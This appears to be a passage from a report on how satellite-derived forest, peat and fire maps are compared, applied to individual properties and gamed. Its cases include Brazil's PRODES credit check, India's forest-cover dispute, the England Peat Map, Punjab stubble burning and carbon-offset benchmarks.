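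The same confusion can arise for the whole world. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the remaining budget for 1.5°C of warming at 150 Gt and this year's emissions at 43.3 Gt, so the budget would last about three and a half years. Using the inventories' land figures instead would lower the yearly total to roughly 35 Gt and make the budget appear to last most of a year longer, although just as much CO₂ would be entering the air. Emissions taken from inventories must therefore be paired with a smaller budget. The IPCC meeting's proposal to publish both versions is important because a reader who sees only the translated figure could easily compare it with the wrong budget.

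### Brazil's deforestation alerts in 2019

Brazil's National Institute for Space Research (INPE) monitors the Amazon with two systems. DETER issues frequent alerts so that inspectors can reach a clearing quickly. PRODES uses sharper images to produce the official annual figure, which runs from August to July and counts only the clear-cutting of old forest. In 2019 trained analysts outlined the clearings in both systems by eye, so the dispute that year was not about machine learning.

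DETER's alerts for June 2019 covered 920 square kilometres, 88% more than in June 2018. On 19 July President Jair Bolsonaro told foreign journalists that INPE's figures were false, and suggested that its director, Ricardo Galvão, might be serving a non-governmental organisation. Galvão publicly defended the data. The environment minister, Ricardo Salles, argued that some of the clearing in the June alerts had happened earlier. The government dismissed Galvão in early August. INPE published a preliminary annual count that November and later revised it to the figure below.

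| Square kilometres | August 2017–July 2018 | August 2018–July 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETER alerts | 4,572 | 6,833 | +49% |
| PRODES annual count | 7,536 | 10,129 | +34% |
| Alerts as a share of the annual count | 61% | 67% | |

Salles had a point about how alerts are defined. Each alert is dated by when the clearing was detected, so a cloudy spring can push older clearings into June, and one month's alerts are weak evidence of a trend. Comparing whole years removes most of this problem, because an April clearing detected in June still falls in the same August–July year. Only clearings made before August 2018 but detected later would distort the comparison, and alerts still rose by half.

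The alerts also missed about a third of the cleared area recorded in the annual count, and they exaggerated the increase because they caught a larger share of the clearing in the second year. PRODES, INPE's more careful method, still showed an increase. It was not a fully independent check because it came from the same institute, but its analysts worked from different images and INPE publishes the maps for anyone to inspect.

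The rest of the disagreement was political. The dispute over dates had no bearing on Bolsonaro's accusation that the institute was dishonest, and the government removed Galvão about three months before the release of the annual figure that could have settled the question.

### India and Global Forest Watch

In 2024 India's environmental court, the National Green Tribunal, took up a press report that the country had lost 2.33 million hectares of tree cover since 2000, according to Global Forest Watch. The government replied on 16 November that forest cover had grown by 59,891 square kilometres, or about 6 million hectares, between 2001 and 2021, and the area of trees in smaller patches outside forests by another 14,277 square kilometres, according to Outlook Business' *MoEFCC, FSI Refute Data Claiming Loss of 2.33 Million Hectares of Forest*.

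These claims are compatible because Global Forest Watch reported gross loss and the government reported net change. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, gives a similar pair of figures for 2021–2023, with a loss of 4,380 square kilometres on Global Forest Watch and an official gain of 1,446. If both figures were right and covered the same kinds of trees, India's gross gain in tree cover would have been 5,826 square kilometres in two years.

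The carbon figures also measure different things. Global Forest Watch put emissions from tree cover loss at 51 million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent a year. The government replied that forest carbon had risen by 263 million tonnes between 2013 and 2021, so "the question of emission" did not arise. That rise is a net figure, equivalent to about 120 million tonnes of CO₂ a year. It would be compatible with gross emissions of 51 million tonnes if growing trees absorbed about 170 million. The government was entitled to call its forests a net sink, even if people were clearing some of them.

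The two sides also disagree about how much forest exists. The official survey reports about 71.2 million hectares, counting any land over one hectare with more than 10% canopy, whatever its use, so it includes orchards, bamboo and palms. Global Forest Watch's *What's Happening In India's Forests?* applies the same 10% threshold but finds 39.1 million hectares of natural forest and 3.7 million of plantations, which leaves a gap of about 28 million hectares. Some of the gap must come from orchards and other trees on farmland. Some is probably error in the global map, because Global Forest Watch acknowledges that its methods are tuned to humid tropical forest, and much of India's forest is dry and open.

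The published figures don't allow a precise breakdown of the gap. The Quint, an Indian news site, quotes researcher Soumitra Ghosh as complaining that the official report does not show how much of the cover is natural forest and how much is plantation. This matters because a plantation can replace a natural forest without changing the total cover. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reports that 95% of the tree cover loss recorded on Global Forest Watch between 2013 and 2023 was in natural forests.

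The government's position hardened during 2024. In August the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change's *Loss of forest cover* (2024), a parliamentary answer, said that Global Forest Watch used "different criteria and methodology", which was fair. By November the government was telling the tribunal that the data were "devoid of the facts" and not based on internationally accepted criteria. But Global Forest Watch can apply the 10% threshold too, and FAO's definition excludes orchards, which India's includes. India also aims to have forest cover on 33% of its land. Critics quoted in CarbonCopy's *Are India’s forests really growing?* say that the broad definition serves to show compliance with that goal and with climate targets. The definition helps the government's case, but this alone does not show that officials chose it for that reason.

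### Comparing two estimates

A working group at the IPCC meeting in Ispra recommended aligning key definitions and land areas before comparing methods, carbon stocks and activities country by country. The same order works for comparing two forest maps, with period and resolution also aligned first. If an environmental group reports that a country lost 100,000 hectares of forest in 2025 and the government reports 40,000, an analyst who has the group's map can adjust the group's figure step by step until it measures the same thing as the government's.

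| Step | Change to the group's figure (ha) | Result (ha) |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure | | 100,000 |
| Definition: take out timber stands that owners replanted | −30,000 | 70,000 |
| Area: take out land beyond the region the government monitors | −5,000 | 65,000 |
| Period: move from the calendar year to August–July | −8,000 | 57,000 |
| Resolution: take out clearings under 6.25 hectares | −7,000 | 50,000 |

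The definition step should also establish whether each figure is gross or net, and the period step should establish whether a date records when the land was cleared or when the clearing was detected. In this example, the gap between the estimates falls from 60,000 hectares to 10,000.

It is worth asking which estimate is wrong only after accounting for differences in definition. If the standard errors are 5,000 hectares for the group and 4,000 for the government, and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(5,000² + 4,000²), or about 6,400 hectares. A gap of 10,000 hectares is about 1.6 times that, so chance could explain it. If both standard errors were 2,000 hectares, the gap would be about 3.5 times the standard error of the difference, and at least one estimate would almost certainly be biased. The analyst could then have people check a random sample of locations,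 including some where the two maps agree.

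## National maps applied to single properties

A map can support an accurate national total and still be a poor basis for a decision about one property. Errors that cancel out across a country matter little when comparing national totals. On a single farm, nothing offsets an error, and the owner can lose a loan or a grant because of it.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a country has 1,000,000 rural properties and owners cleared forest on 1% of them. A map flags 95% of the properties with clearing and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

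| Properties | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Not cleared | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 29,300 | 970,700 | 1,000,000 |

The map is right about 98% of all properties, but owners had cleared forest on only 9,500 of the 29,300 it flagged, or 32%. A bank that refused credit to every flagged owner would make about two wrong refusals for each correct one. Properties without clearing outnumber the others by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging just 2% of them produces more wrong flags than correct ones. Statisticians call the share of properties with clearing, here 1%, the base rate. If it were 10%, 84% of the same map's flags would be right, and if it were 0.1%, fewer than 5% would be.

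An office that has measured both error rates on a random sample can still correct the national total. The formula from the care-worker example gives (0.0293 − 0.02) ÷ (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.01, which is exactly the true 1%. The correction shows how many flags are false but not which farms they fall on.

Error rates per hectare also differ from error rates per property. If a map wrongly marks an average of one patch as cleared per 5,000 hectares, at random locations, a 100-hectare farm has a 2% chance of containing at least one false patch, and a 1,000-hectare farm has an 18% chance.

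### The England Peat Map

Natural England, the government's adviser on nature, published the England Peat Map in May 2025. Machine-learning models produced most of its layers, including the extent and depth of peaty soil and the drains and bare patches on upland peat. *A new peat map for England* (Waters and Jones, 2025) reports that the models used field data from over 300,000 points and that the map is over 95% accurate for the extent of peaty soil. For each ten-metre square, a model predicts the probability of peaty soil, and the map shows peat wherever that probability is at least 40%.

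The *England Peat Map User Guide* (Hunt, Webb and colleagues, 2025) says the map is more reliable for regions and counties than for individual sites, because overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel out over large areas. The map is also less reliable in the lowlands, where there are few measurements of peat thickness.

The error matrix in *England Peat Map Technical Supplement to the Final Report* (Kratz, Dixon and colleagues, 2025) shows that the model found peat at 26,825 of the 27,827 test points that had it (96%) and wrongly predicted it at 4,083 of the 82,823 that did not (5%). About a quarter of the test points had peat. Where peat is rarer, a square mapped as peat is much less likely to be peat, even at the same error rates. The last column uses the supplement's rates for a stricter 90% threshold.

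| Share of land with peaty soil | Mapped squares that are peaty, 40% threshold | Mapped squares that are peaty, 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, about the same as the test data | 87% | 93% |
| 10% | 68% | 81% |
| 1% | 16% | 28% |

The stricter threshold would miss 20% of the peaty points instead of 4%. That would be worse for a national carbon estimate but might be better for decisions about farms. Natural England publishes the probability for every square, so users can set their own threshold. These figures may be too favourable for ordinary farmland, because much of the data came from peat partnerships and other outside organisations, whose surveys probably concentrated on land in or near known peat, and the test points came from the same collection.

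Farmers have reported errors of the kind expected from the table. In Farmers Weekly's *Flawed peat map risks land use and funding mistakes*, Dartmoor farmer Cat Frampton describes rock, water and shadows mapped as peat. Frampton blames too little testing in areas without peat. Three quarters of the test points had no peat, but few of them may have been on terrain like Dartmoor's granite. In the comments under Waters and Jones's post, one reader notes that the map gives Haytor, a granite outcrop, 87 centimetres of peat. An agronomist says that a West Devon field mapped with over a metre of peat is mineral soil, and suspects that the model mistook dark slurry for peat, though nobody has confirmed this. Another reader names a fen near Exeter that the map leaves out. These reports cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because people who found nothing wrong had little reason to write.

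Kratz and colleagues' figures support the complaint about shadows, which concerns the bare peat layer. In their test the model was right about 97% of all pixels, but its precision was 60%, meaning that only 60% of the pixels it marked as bare peat were bare peat. Natural England's *AI4Peat*, the official transparency record for the upland drainage layer, reports 93% accuracy but only 6% precision for the model that maps haggs, the steep eroded edges of peat. The training data for the drainage layer has large gaps in areas including Dartmoor, Exmoor and the Lake District.

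Some disagreements may come from the definition. The map counts any soil layer at least 10 centimetres thick with at least 20% organic matter, even if it lies under a metre of other soil, and many farmers would not call that peat. Soil is also hard to judge in the field. Laboratory tests corrected the surveyors' description in 953 of 1,747 samples, though the surveyors mostly sent in soil they had identified as peaty or were unsure about. A soil test is therefore better evidence in a dispute than either the map or a farmer's visual judgement.

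Natural England told the farmers that the map is not a regulatory mechanism, that nobody should use it alone to justify action at a site, and that decisions need checks on the ground. It invited them to send in survey data that meet a draft standard. In July 2025 a member of parliament asked how the government had assured the accuracy of the AI-derived data. In *Peatlands*, the minister, Creagh (2025), cited external peer review, checks against field surveys, and a year of trials by users in the environment department and its agencies. These steps test the method and the national result, but they don't measure how often the map is wrong about an individual farm, and landowners were not among the trial users Creagh mentioned.

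The advice against site use may also be left out when other bodies use the map. Farmers Weekly reports that the Forestry Commission has built the data into its tools and that the government's Land Use Framework refers to the map, both without clear warnings. The AI4Peat record lists appeals and review as "N/A". That is reasonable for a tool that makes no decisions, but it leaves landowners with no obvious place to object if someone else bases a decision on the map.

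### Brazil's credit check

Brazil's rules tie a landowner's access to rural credit, much of which the state subsidises, to a national map. In December 2024 the National Monetary Council (CMN), which sets the rules for bank lending, told banks to check whether a property had lost native vegetation after 31 July 2019 before granting this credit. The check uses PRODES, the annual clearing map from the space research institute INPE. The council has since postponed the check twice, and *CMN Resolution No. 5,303* (2026) gives the later dates.

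| Decision | Start of the check |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 January 2026 for all properties |
| December 2025 | 1 April 2026 above four fiscal modules, 4 January 2027 for the rest |
| May 2026 | 4 January 2027 above fifteen modules, 1 July 2027 from four to fifteen, 3 January 2028 for the rest |

The check was therefore compulsory for only about six weeks, from 1 April to 12 May 2026, and only for larger properties. Some lenders screen borrowers anyway. *BNDES veta R$ 1,1 bi em crédito para donos de terras* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) reports that the state development bank refused R$1.1 billion in credit to owners of land with alerts of illegal clearing. But the delay means other lenders can keep financing land with alerts. *Crédito rural financiou R$ 92,4 bi em áreas com alertas ambientais* (Cardoso, 2026) reports that about 15% of public rural credit between 2019 and 2025 went to properties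 with alerts of clearing or degradation. That figure comes from MapBiomas, a Brazilian mapping network that records all loss of native vegetation without judging whether it was legal, so it does not measure illegal lending.

Analysts were still drawing the PRODES outlines by eye during the 2019 dispute, and it is unclear how much software now assists them. The automated part of the credit check comes afterwards, when computers at the environment ministry (MMA) overlay the outlines on the farm boundaries in the national rural land register. The ministry's *Nota Explicativa da Metodologia* describes a simple intersection of the two datasets, with no significant changes to either.

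The ministry then adds up all the clearing on a property since July 2019. It lists the property if the sum exceeds 6.25 hectares in the Amazon, 5 hectares in the Cerrado savanna and the Pantanal wetland, or 2 hectares elsewhere. Properties with a suspended or cancelled registration are listed whatever the area. The national rate instead applies a limit to each clearing. For 2025, INPE (2025) mapped Amazon clearings above one hectare but counted only those above 6.25 hectares in the rate. If the ministry's data include the smaller outlines, an Amazon farm with four separate two-hectare clearings would be on the banks' list, but none of the clearings would count towards the national rate.

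### False alarms and legal clearing

Farm groups often call every unjustified flag a false positive, but the term covers several situations that need different remedies.

| What happened on the land | Is the outline correct? | What would settle the case |
|---|---|---|
| The owner replaced an old orchard or a eucalyptus plantation | No, the vegetation was not native | A technical report, and a correction by INPE |
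| The owner cleared native vegetation with a permit | Yes | The permit |
| A neighbour cleared land, and the registered boundaries overlap | Yes, but the flag is on the wrong farm | A corrected boundary |
| Someone cleared the land before August 2019, but cloud delayed the mapping | Yes, but the date is wrong | Older images |
| The owner cleared native vegetation without a permit | Yes | A recovery plan or an agreement with the environment agency |

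Only the first row is a mapping error like the one in the base-rate example. A more accurate map would not help the owner in the second row, who needs a database of permits linked to the outlines. The finance ministry's proposal for the first postponement, *Voto 82/2025–CMN* (Ministério da Fazenda, 2025), states that the available data cannot show conclusively whether each clearing was legal and do not include every permit the states have issued.

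Goulart, Rios and Ananias (2026) give examples of both kinds in *Nota Técnica CNA Nº 09/2026*, a technical note from the Confederation of Agriculture and Livestock of Brazil (CNA). They describe farmers who lost access to credit or insurance after removing an old orchard, preparing fallow land for planting, or replacing eucalyptus with coffee. They also object that PRODES does not distinguish legal from illegal clearing. They note that the authorities have analysed only 7.2% of the entries in the land register, so most of the boundaries used in the check are those declared by the owners. DATAGRO, an agricultural consultancy, counts 5.4 million PRODES records on rural properties up to October 2025, but that total combines all five rows of the table.

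The number of cases that belong in the first row is disputed. Nassar (2026), in *Paradoxo do Prodes, eficiência no monitoramento, lentidão na regularização*, argues from experience that false positives are exceptions in the Amazon, where PRODES dates from the late 1980s, but accepts the farm groups' view that they are recurrent in the Cerrado, where mapping began in 2018. Nassar heads the association of Brazil's vegetable oil companies, which buy from farmers and need a workable way to screen them, so this is informed testimony but not a measured error rate.

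INPE's *Nota sobre a acuracia dos dados Prodes* (2026) cites a test by the National Institute of the Atlantic Forest on 2,084 sample points. Overall accuracy was 99% for separating natural vegetation from recent clearing, and 88% when the test included older clearing. Overall accuracy does not show how many flags are false. If 1% of the land was recently cleared and the map is wrong about 1% of the land, half of the flags could be false, or none could, depending on whether the errors are false alarms or missed clearings. INPE also points out that users contest few outlines, but this is only partly reassuring because most owners had little reason to contest an outline before their credit depended on it.

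### The Supreme Court challenge

On 15 April 2026, two weeks after the check began, the CNA asked the Supreme Court to suspend it. According to DATAGRO, the CNA argued that the rule punishes farmers before they can defend themselves, because credit stops while the bank examines their documents. It objected in particular that the bank has no deadline for its review, and a loan that arrives after planting may be useless. The case went to Justice Gilmar Mendes.

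The ministry partly answers this in its note, which states that an overlap creates no presumption of illegality. In practice, though, owners have to produce the evidence, so the burden of proof has shifted to them. Nassar, who defends PRODES as possibly the best system of its kind in the world, agrees that it was a mistake not to give owners a right of defence. He adds that INPE takes a long time to issue a report on a suspected false positive. He blames most of the backlash on the lack of a quick way for owners to regularise their land and qualify for credit again. Agreements in the Amazon's cattle and grain trades already use PRODES and include such a route.

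It is not clear whether the court has ruled. The council's postponement in May gave farmers most of the immediate relief they wanted while leaving the rule in place. In October, *Adiamento de nova regra do crédito rural beneficia propriedades desmatadas no MT* (Bronoski, 2026) still gave January 2028 as the date for full enforcement, so the suit had evidently not overturned the rule by then. It also identifies farms in Mato Grosso with records of illegal clearing that received subsidised credit this year and might have been refused under the original timetable. The delay prevented some wrong refusals but allowed some wrong approvals, and both kinds of error harm people.

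The phased timetable reduces the harm to small farmers by starting with larger properties. In a study that the finance ministry cites, properties smaller than four fiscal modules make up 85% of those at risk of refusal but only 33% of the clearing. The larger properties therefore account for two thirds of the cleared area but only 15% of the flagged properties, and their owners are better able to pay for a technical report.

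### The European cut-off date

Exporters to the European Union must also comply with its deforestation regulation, which bars listed products, such as beef, soy and coffee, if they come from land deforested after 31 December 2020. The ban covers legal clearing too, so a Brazilian permit does not exempt a product. In 2023 the Joint Research Centre published a global map of 2020 forest cover to help companies assess this risk. At the time, the European Commission presented it as an optional aid with no legal force, so a plot's status on the map did not determine whether its products complied. The EU has since amended the regulation.

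Brazil has made its own map for the same purpose. A PRODES year ends in July, so forest cleared in October 2020 is counted in the 2021 PRODES year, although it was cleared before the European cut-off. A buyer who relied only on PRODES years could reject a compliant farm because of this five-month mismatch. To supplement the PRODES record, INPE (2025) used Sentinel-2 images to map clearing visible up to 31 December 2020, with a minimum area of half a hectare. The two tests can also give opposite results for the same land. Forest cleared without a permit in October 2019 counts against the owner in the Brazilian credit check but falls before the European cut-off.

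### What a fair appeal needs

Any of these schemes could measure its **property-level error rate** by checking a random sample of flagged properties on the ground or in better images. With 400 properties and a true rate of 32%, the 95% interval would be about ±5 percentage points. Each region should be sampled separately, since error rates may differ between the Amazon and the Cerrado, and checkers should record which row of the earlier table each case belongs to. A sample of unflagged properties would show how much clearing the map misses.

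The burden of proof should depend on the error rate. If only 32% of flags are right, a flag justifies a closer look, but it would be unfair to make the owner disprove it. Suppose the authority's reviewers then examine detailed images of all 29,300 flagged properties, confirming 95% of the real clearings and wrongly confirming 5% of the false alarms. They would confirm 9,025 real cases and 990 false ones, so 90% of the confirmed flags would be right. The authority could then reasonably ask the owner for a permit or a counter-report. The reviewers need different images from the ones behind the map, because they may otherwise mistake the same shadow for a clearing.

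A deadline needs a rule for what happens when the authority misses it. At present, delay hurts the owner, so the reviewer has little reason to hurry. AIBA (2026), a growers' association in Bahia, advises farmers to take their documents to the bank 60 to 90 days ahead, and to seek a court order as a last resort if the bank will not examine them. A fairer rule would let the loan go ahead if the authority misses the deadline, with a clause that withdraws the subsidised terms if the owner later loses the appeal. Brazilian rural credit contracts already contain a similar clause for borrowers who break environmental rules during the loan.

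**Feeding corrections back into the map** saves an owner from having to prove the same error every year. The Brazilian ministry sends disputes about outlines to INPE and updates its list whenever INPE updates its data, so a correction in INPE's data should reach every bank. A technical report that satisfies one bank does not by itself change the outline. In England, a correction would also have to reach the bodies that have copied the peat map.

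Appeals can make the national total less accurate, however, because owners contest false alarms but don't report clearings that the map missed. Suppose owners cleared 10,000 properties, and a map misses 1,000 of them and wrongly flags 1,000 others, so its count is correct. If appeals remove 800 of the false flags, the count falls to 9,200, which is 8% too low, even though the map is now more accurate for individual properties. The agency should record these corrections separately and keep estimating the national total from a random sample.

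## Incentives to game the measurements

Once a loan, a fine or a payment depends on a map, people have a reason to learn how the map works. A landowner who knows the smallest clearing the map records can keep each clearing below that size. A government or a carbon project can often choose which map, growth rate or benchmark to use in its report, even though it cannot alter what the satellite records.

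These two kinds of gaming need different remedies. A second sensor may expose landowners and farmers, who change the thing being measured. But a reporting office changes the calculation, so a second sensor may only give it one more result to choose from. In both cases, independent data can show that an official figure has become inaccurate, but rarely why.

### Clearing outside the monitored forest

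Brazil began using PRODES, INPE's yearly map of Amazon clearing, for enforcement in 2008. Municipalities with a lot of clearing faced limits on credit, and officials matched the mapped outlines with property records to fine owners or embargo their land. The official clearing rate later fell from about 12,000 square kilometres a year in 2008 to about 5,000. *DETERing Deforestation in the Amazon* (2021) describes satellite surveillance and enforcement as the core of a strategy under which clearing fell by nearly 85% in less than a decade.

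That fall comes from INPE's own data. *Are Brazil's Deforesters Avoiding Detection?* (Richards, Arima and colleagues, 2016) compared PRODES with Global Forest Change, which Brazil did not use for enforcement.

| Average yearly loss in the Amazon (km²) | 2002–2008 | 2009–2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRODES | 19,000 | 5,000 | −74% |
| Global Forest Change | 20,000 | 10,000 | −50% |

The difference between the two was statistically significant only in the second period. By comparing trends across 4,931 grid cells, the team estimated that PRODES missed about 9,000 square kilometres of clearing after 2008. The gap came from the system's rules and not from a model, because PRODES left out clearings under 6.25 hectares, regrown forest and dry forest. It was widest in northern Mato Grosso and north-eastern Pará, where valuable land gave owners a motive to avoid PRODES and many had learned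 how to do so from the mapping experts they hired to register their properties.

The evidence of a gap between PRODES and Global Forest Change is stronger than the evidence that anyone moved a clearing to escape detection. About 73% of the loss in PRODES also appears in Global Forest Change. If that share was constant, Global Forest Change alone recorded about 6,100 square kilometres of loss a year before 2009 and 6,400 afterwards. Enforcement could have produced this pattern by deterring clearing only in the areas PRODES monitored. But weaker markets for beef and soy should have reduced clearing everywhere, and unmonitored clearing did not fall, so evasion remains possible.

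Global Forest Change is also an imperfect benchmark. It counts forest that burns as well as forest that people clear, and the loss it recorded peaked in 2010 and 2012, when fires peaked too. A change to its algorithm for the years from 2011 onward also increased the loss it detected.

A more direct test is whether clearings became smaller. *Pervasive rise of small-scale deforestation in Amazonia* (Kalamandeen et al., 2018) compared 2001–2007 with 2008–2014 across the whole Amazon, including Brazil's neighbours. The number of new clearings under one hectare rose by 34%, while the number above 50 hectares fell by 46%. This is consistent with evasion, but also with a policy that deterred large ranchers and left small farmers alone. An unusual number of clearings just below 6.25 hectares would be better evidence of intent, because there is no farming reason to stop at that size.

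Bustamante, Valeriano and colleagues (2017), several of whom worked at INPE, replied in *Are Brazil deforesters avoiding detection?* that the analysis was biased and not very robust. In a rejoinder, *Enforcement Evasion Highlights Need for Better Satellite‐Based Forest Governance*, Richards, Cohn and colleagues (2017) repeated that enforcement had caused PRODES to capture a declining share of clearing. The evidence is stronger for the decline than for enforcement as its cause. *Non-deforestation drivers of fires are increasingly important sources of aerosol* found that fires and their emissions, relative to official deforestation, were two to three times higher in 2009–2016 than in 2001–2008. Either other causes of fire had become more important or the official figure was missing more clearing.

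Richards and colleagues calculated that clearing in 2009–2013 released about 250 million tonnes of carbon based on PRODES data and more than 500 million based on Global Forest Change data. A country that uses its enforcement map as activity data for its greenhouse gas inventory will tend to overstate its progress, even if every landowner is honest.

### Burning after the satellites have passed

Farmers in Punjab and Haryana, in north-west India, have only a few weeks between harvesting rice and sowing wheat, and many burn the leftover straw to clear the fields. The smoke worsens Delhi's air, so the authorities fine farmers and publish a count of fires each season. CEEW, a Delhi research organisation, explains that satellites can detect either the heat of a live fire or the scar it leaves. The official count relies mainly on heat. Software flags any pixel that is much hotter than its surroundings,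 using fixed rules rather than a trained model. The satellites pass over at set times, roughly between 10:30 am and 2 pm, so a fire lit at 5 pm has usually gone out before the next pass.

Weather satellites that stay above one spot record the region all day, though less sharply. Indian Space Research Organisation scientists used them to time the burning and found that fires peaked at about 1:30 pm and died down by 3:30 pm in 2020, but peaked at about 5 pm in 2024. The Week's *Satellites missing most farm fires in Punjab Haryana* (2025) reports a similar analysis by iFOREST, an Indian environmental research group, which found that the share of large fires in Punjab occurring after 3 pm rose from 3% in 2021 to more than 90% in 2024 and 2025.

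In *Timing the Flames*, Jethva (2026) found the same shift in data from a South Korean satellite, beginning in 2022. Jethva, a Morgan State University scientist based at NASA, had noticed that the haze recorded from space was increasing while fire counts fell. The table compares Jethva's estimates with the official season totals, which cover 15 September to 30 November.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
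| Official count, Punjab | 10,909 | 5,114 | 7,206 |
| Official count, Haryana | about 1,400 | 662 | 362 |
| Jethva's estimates, both states | fewer fires than in 2025 | more fires than in 2024 | about 34,000 by 9 November, against about 4,500 reported |

The 2024 figure for Punjab comes from Gandhiok (2025), in *Data*, the 2025 figures from NDTV, and the 2026 figures from Bajwa (2026), in *Punjab logs highest number of stubble burning cases*. In 2025, the official and independent series moved in opposite directions. The official count fell by half to its lowest level, while NASA's *New Timing for Stubble Burning in India* reports that Jethva found more fires that year than in 2024, 2020 or 2019.

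The count of 34,000 in NDTV's *Punjab, Haryana Report 4,500 Farm Fires. NASA Scientist Gives 34,000 Count* (2026) is harder to interpret. Hindustan Times' *New estimates show farm fires may be vastly undercounted in Punjab, Haryana* (2026) calls it an empirical estimate and notes that each fire detected by India's geostationary satellite is a patch several kilometres across. A patch can contain many burning fields, and a long fire can appear in several scans, so the ratio of 34,000 to 4,500 does not measure the undercount precisely.

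Mapping burn scars avoids the problem of timing, because a scar remains until the farmer ploughs the field. According to iFOREST's maps, the burnt area in Punjab fell 37%, from 31,447 square kilometres in 2022 to about 20,000 in 2025, while the official fire count fell 90%. The burnt area per counted fire therefore rose about sixfold, from roughly 60 hectares to 390. Individual fires did not grow that much, so most of the difference must come from fires that the count missed.

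The scar maps probably have errors too. The 2022 figure is about equal to all the land Punjab plants with rice, although some farmers were already baling their straw or ploughing it in. The 37% fall is still right if the maps overstate burning by the same proportion every year, but nobody has shown that the proportion is constant.

The official figures also conflict with each other. *Correct count of farm fires needed* (2026), a Hindustan Times editorial, cites official estimates that farmers burn about a third of Punjab's rice straw. A third of the rice area is about a million hectares, so this year's count of 7,206 fires would mean about 140 hectares per fire, in a state where most farms cover a few hectares.

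It is well established that farmers in Punjab and Haryana changed the time of day when they burn stubble, but their motive is inferred. Deccan Herald's *Punjab Haryana farmers change stubble burning time window to avoid satellite detection* reports that the Indian scientists also found a shorter daily burning period, which they read as "an informed adjustment by farmers to avoid detection". The regulator, the Commission for Air Quality Management (CAQM), accepts this explanation for some farmers. Its *Direction No 99* orders late-evening patrols because some burn then "to evade the satellite recording of the farm fires".

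CAQM still presents the falling count as progress, which is partly true. Business Standard's *Farm fires fall on paper, but are satellites missing evening-hour burning?* (2026) reports that India now has about 350,000 machines for dealing with straw, and that government scientists credit the machines and fines for the decline. The scar maps support a real reduction of a quarter to a third, but not one of 90%.

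The figures are also only weak evidence of stricter enforcement. NewsDrum's *Stubble burning cases drop by 50% in Punjab, Haryana* reports that police cases fell from 6,469 to 2,193 in a year. Cases per counted fire fell too, from about half to just over a third. According to Civilsdaily, an exam-preparation site, CAQM has now asked the space agency for a method of measuring burnt area, although its chairman notes that burnt area does not measure the pollution emitted.

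### Choosing the most favourable map

The office that reports a figure can bias it without any change on the ground. Suppose five maps of a country's forest carbon are equally good. Each is unbiased, with an independent error of 10% (one standard error). An official who wants a high figure compares them and reports the highest. On average the result is too high by

10% × 1.163 = 11.6%,

where 1.163 is the average value of the largest of five random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The bias grows with the number of maps:

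| Maps to choose from | Average overstatement | Chance that the reported figure is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 75% |
| 5 | 11.6% | 97% |
| 10 | 15.4% | 99.9% |

An auditor who examined only the chosen map would find little wrong with it, because it is as good as the others and its 95% interval would contain the truth 88% of the time. The bias comes from choosing it over four other maps, which the auditor never sees. The bias is smaller if the maps share errors, as maps from similar images do. A correlation of 0.5 between their errors reduces it to 8.2%. If the official had averaged the five independent maps instead, the figure would have had no bias and an error of only 4.5%.

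The effect on a payment can be much larger. In the earlier REDD+ example, a country actually emits 4.84 million tonnes (Mt) of CO₂ against a benchmark of 5.50 Mt, which earns it $3.3 million. If it chooses the lowest of five emissions estimates, it will on average report 4.28 Mt and earn $6.1 million.

A measurement can be biased toward a government's target without anyone cheating. An analyst who distrusts surprising results may keep revising a threshold until the total looks plausible. If "plausible" means close to the target, the effect is the same as deliberate manipulation. A Chinese province calculating its gross ecosystem product has similar freedom in choosing prices.

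### Benchmarks and growth models

California's forest offset program shows that a claim can be too high even when every tree measurement is right. The program issues credits that companies can use to cover part of their emissions. Forest owners receive many of these credits at the start, for forest that holds more carbon than the regional average. Suppose half of a region is pine with 200 tonnes of CO₂ per hectare and half is fir with 400, so the average is 300. An owner of ordinary fir forest can claim 100 tonnes per hectare without changing anything, while an owner of ordinary pine has no reason to join.

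Badgley and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, digitised the project records and recalculated the benchmarks from inventory plots of similar forest types. They estimated that the program had issued 30.0 million tonnes of excess credits (90% interval 20.5 to 38.6 million), which was 29.4% of the credits they analysed and worth about $410 million. The California Air Resources Board, which runs the program, disputed the findings and defended its protocol. The study established where projects were located relative to the averages, but not that developers had searched for favourable places. Owners of dense forest would have gained most from joining even if nobody had searched.

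The dispute in Australia is about a model of forest growth. The government issues carbon credits to landholders, mostly in dry grazing country, who let native forest regrow, for example by keeping fewer livestock. A government model, FullCAM, calculates how much carbon a young forest of even age should absorb, and landholders do not have to measure the carbon in the trees. The regulator checks at intervals that the land is becoming forest.

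Macintosh and colleagues (2024, *Communications Earth & Environment*) examined satellite records of woody cover for 182 of these projects. Cover had declined or hardly increased in nearly 80% of them. Changes inside the credited areas largely matched those on neighbouring land outside the projects, which suggests that rainfall mattered more than the landholders' actions. Macintosh once chaired the committee that oversaw the scheme's methods.

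The Clean Energy Regulator rejected the criticism and said its checks showed regrowth. An independent review led by Ian Chubb, a former chief scientist, had already concluded in 2022 that the scheme was fundamentally sound, while recommending changes. Slow regrowth can be hard to detect from satellites, so flat woody cover does not prove that no carbon accumulated, but it still fits poorly with the steady growth the model credits. Landholders could have chosen their land in good faith and still received too many credits, because the model's estimate of growth does not depend on how much the trees actually grew.

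In 2021 the *Washington Post* reported that Malaysia, in its national inventory, had subtracted 243 million tonnes of CO₂ from its 2016 emissions, 73% of the total, for absorption by its land, mainly forests. The newspaper calculated that Malaysia's forests would have to be absorbing carbon about four times as fast as similar forests in Indonesia. The claim amounts to about 13 tonnes of CO₂ per hectare a year over some 18 million hectares, a rate that fits young, fast-growing trees better than a whole country's forests.

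Malaysia's government said in its defence that it had followed the IPCC's guidelines. Those guidelines allow countries to use their own forest growth rates, so following them does not show that the rate is right. If the true rate were half as high, Malaysia's net emissions for 2016 would have been about 210 million tonnes instead of 90 million. Nothing in the public record shows that officials chose the rate to lower the total. Logged forest regrows quickly, and a compiler with few sample plots could have applied that growth rate too widely.

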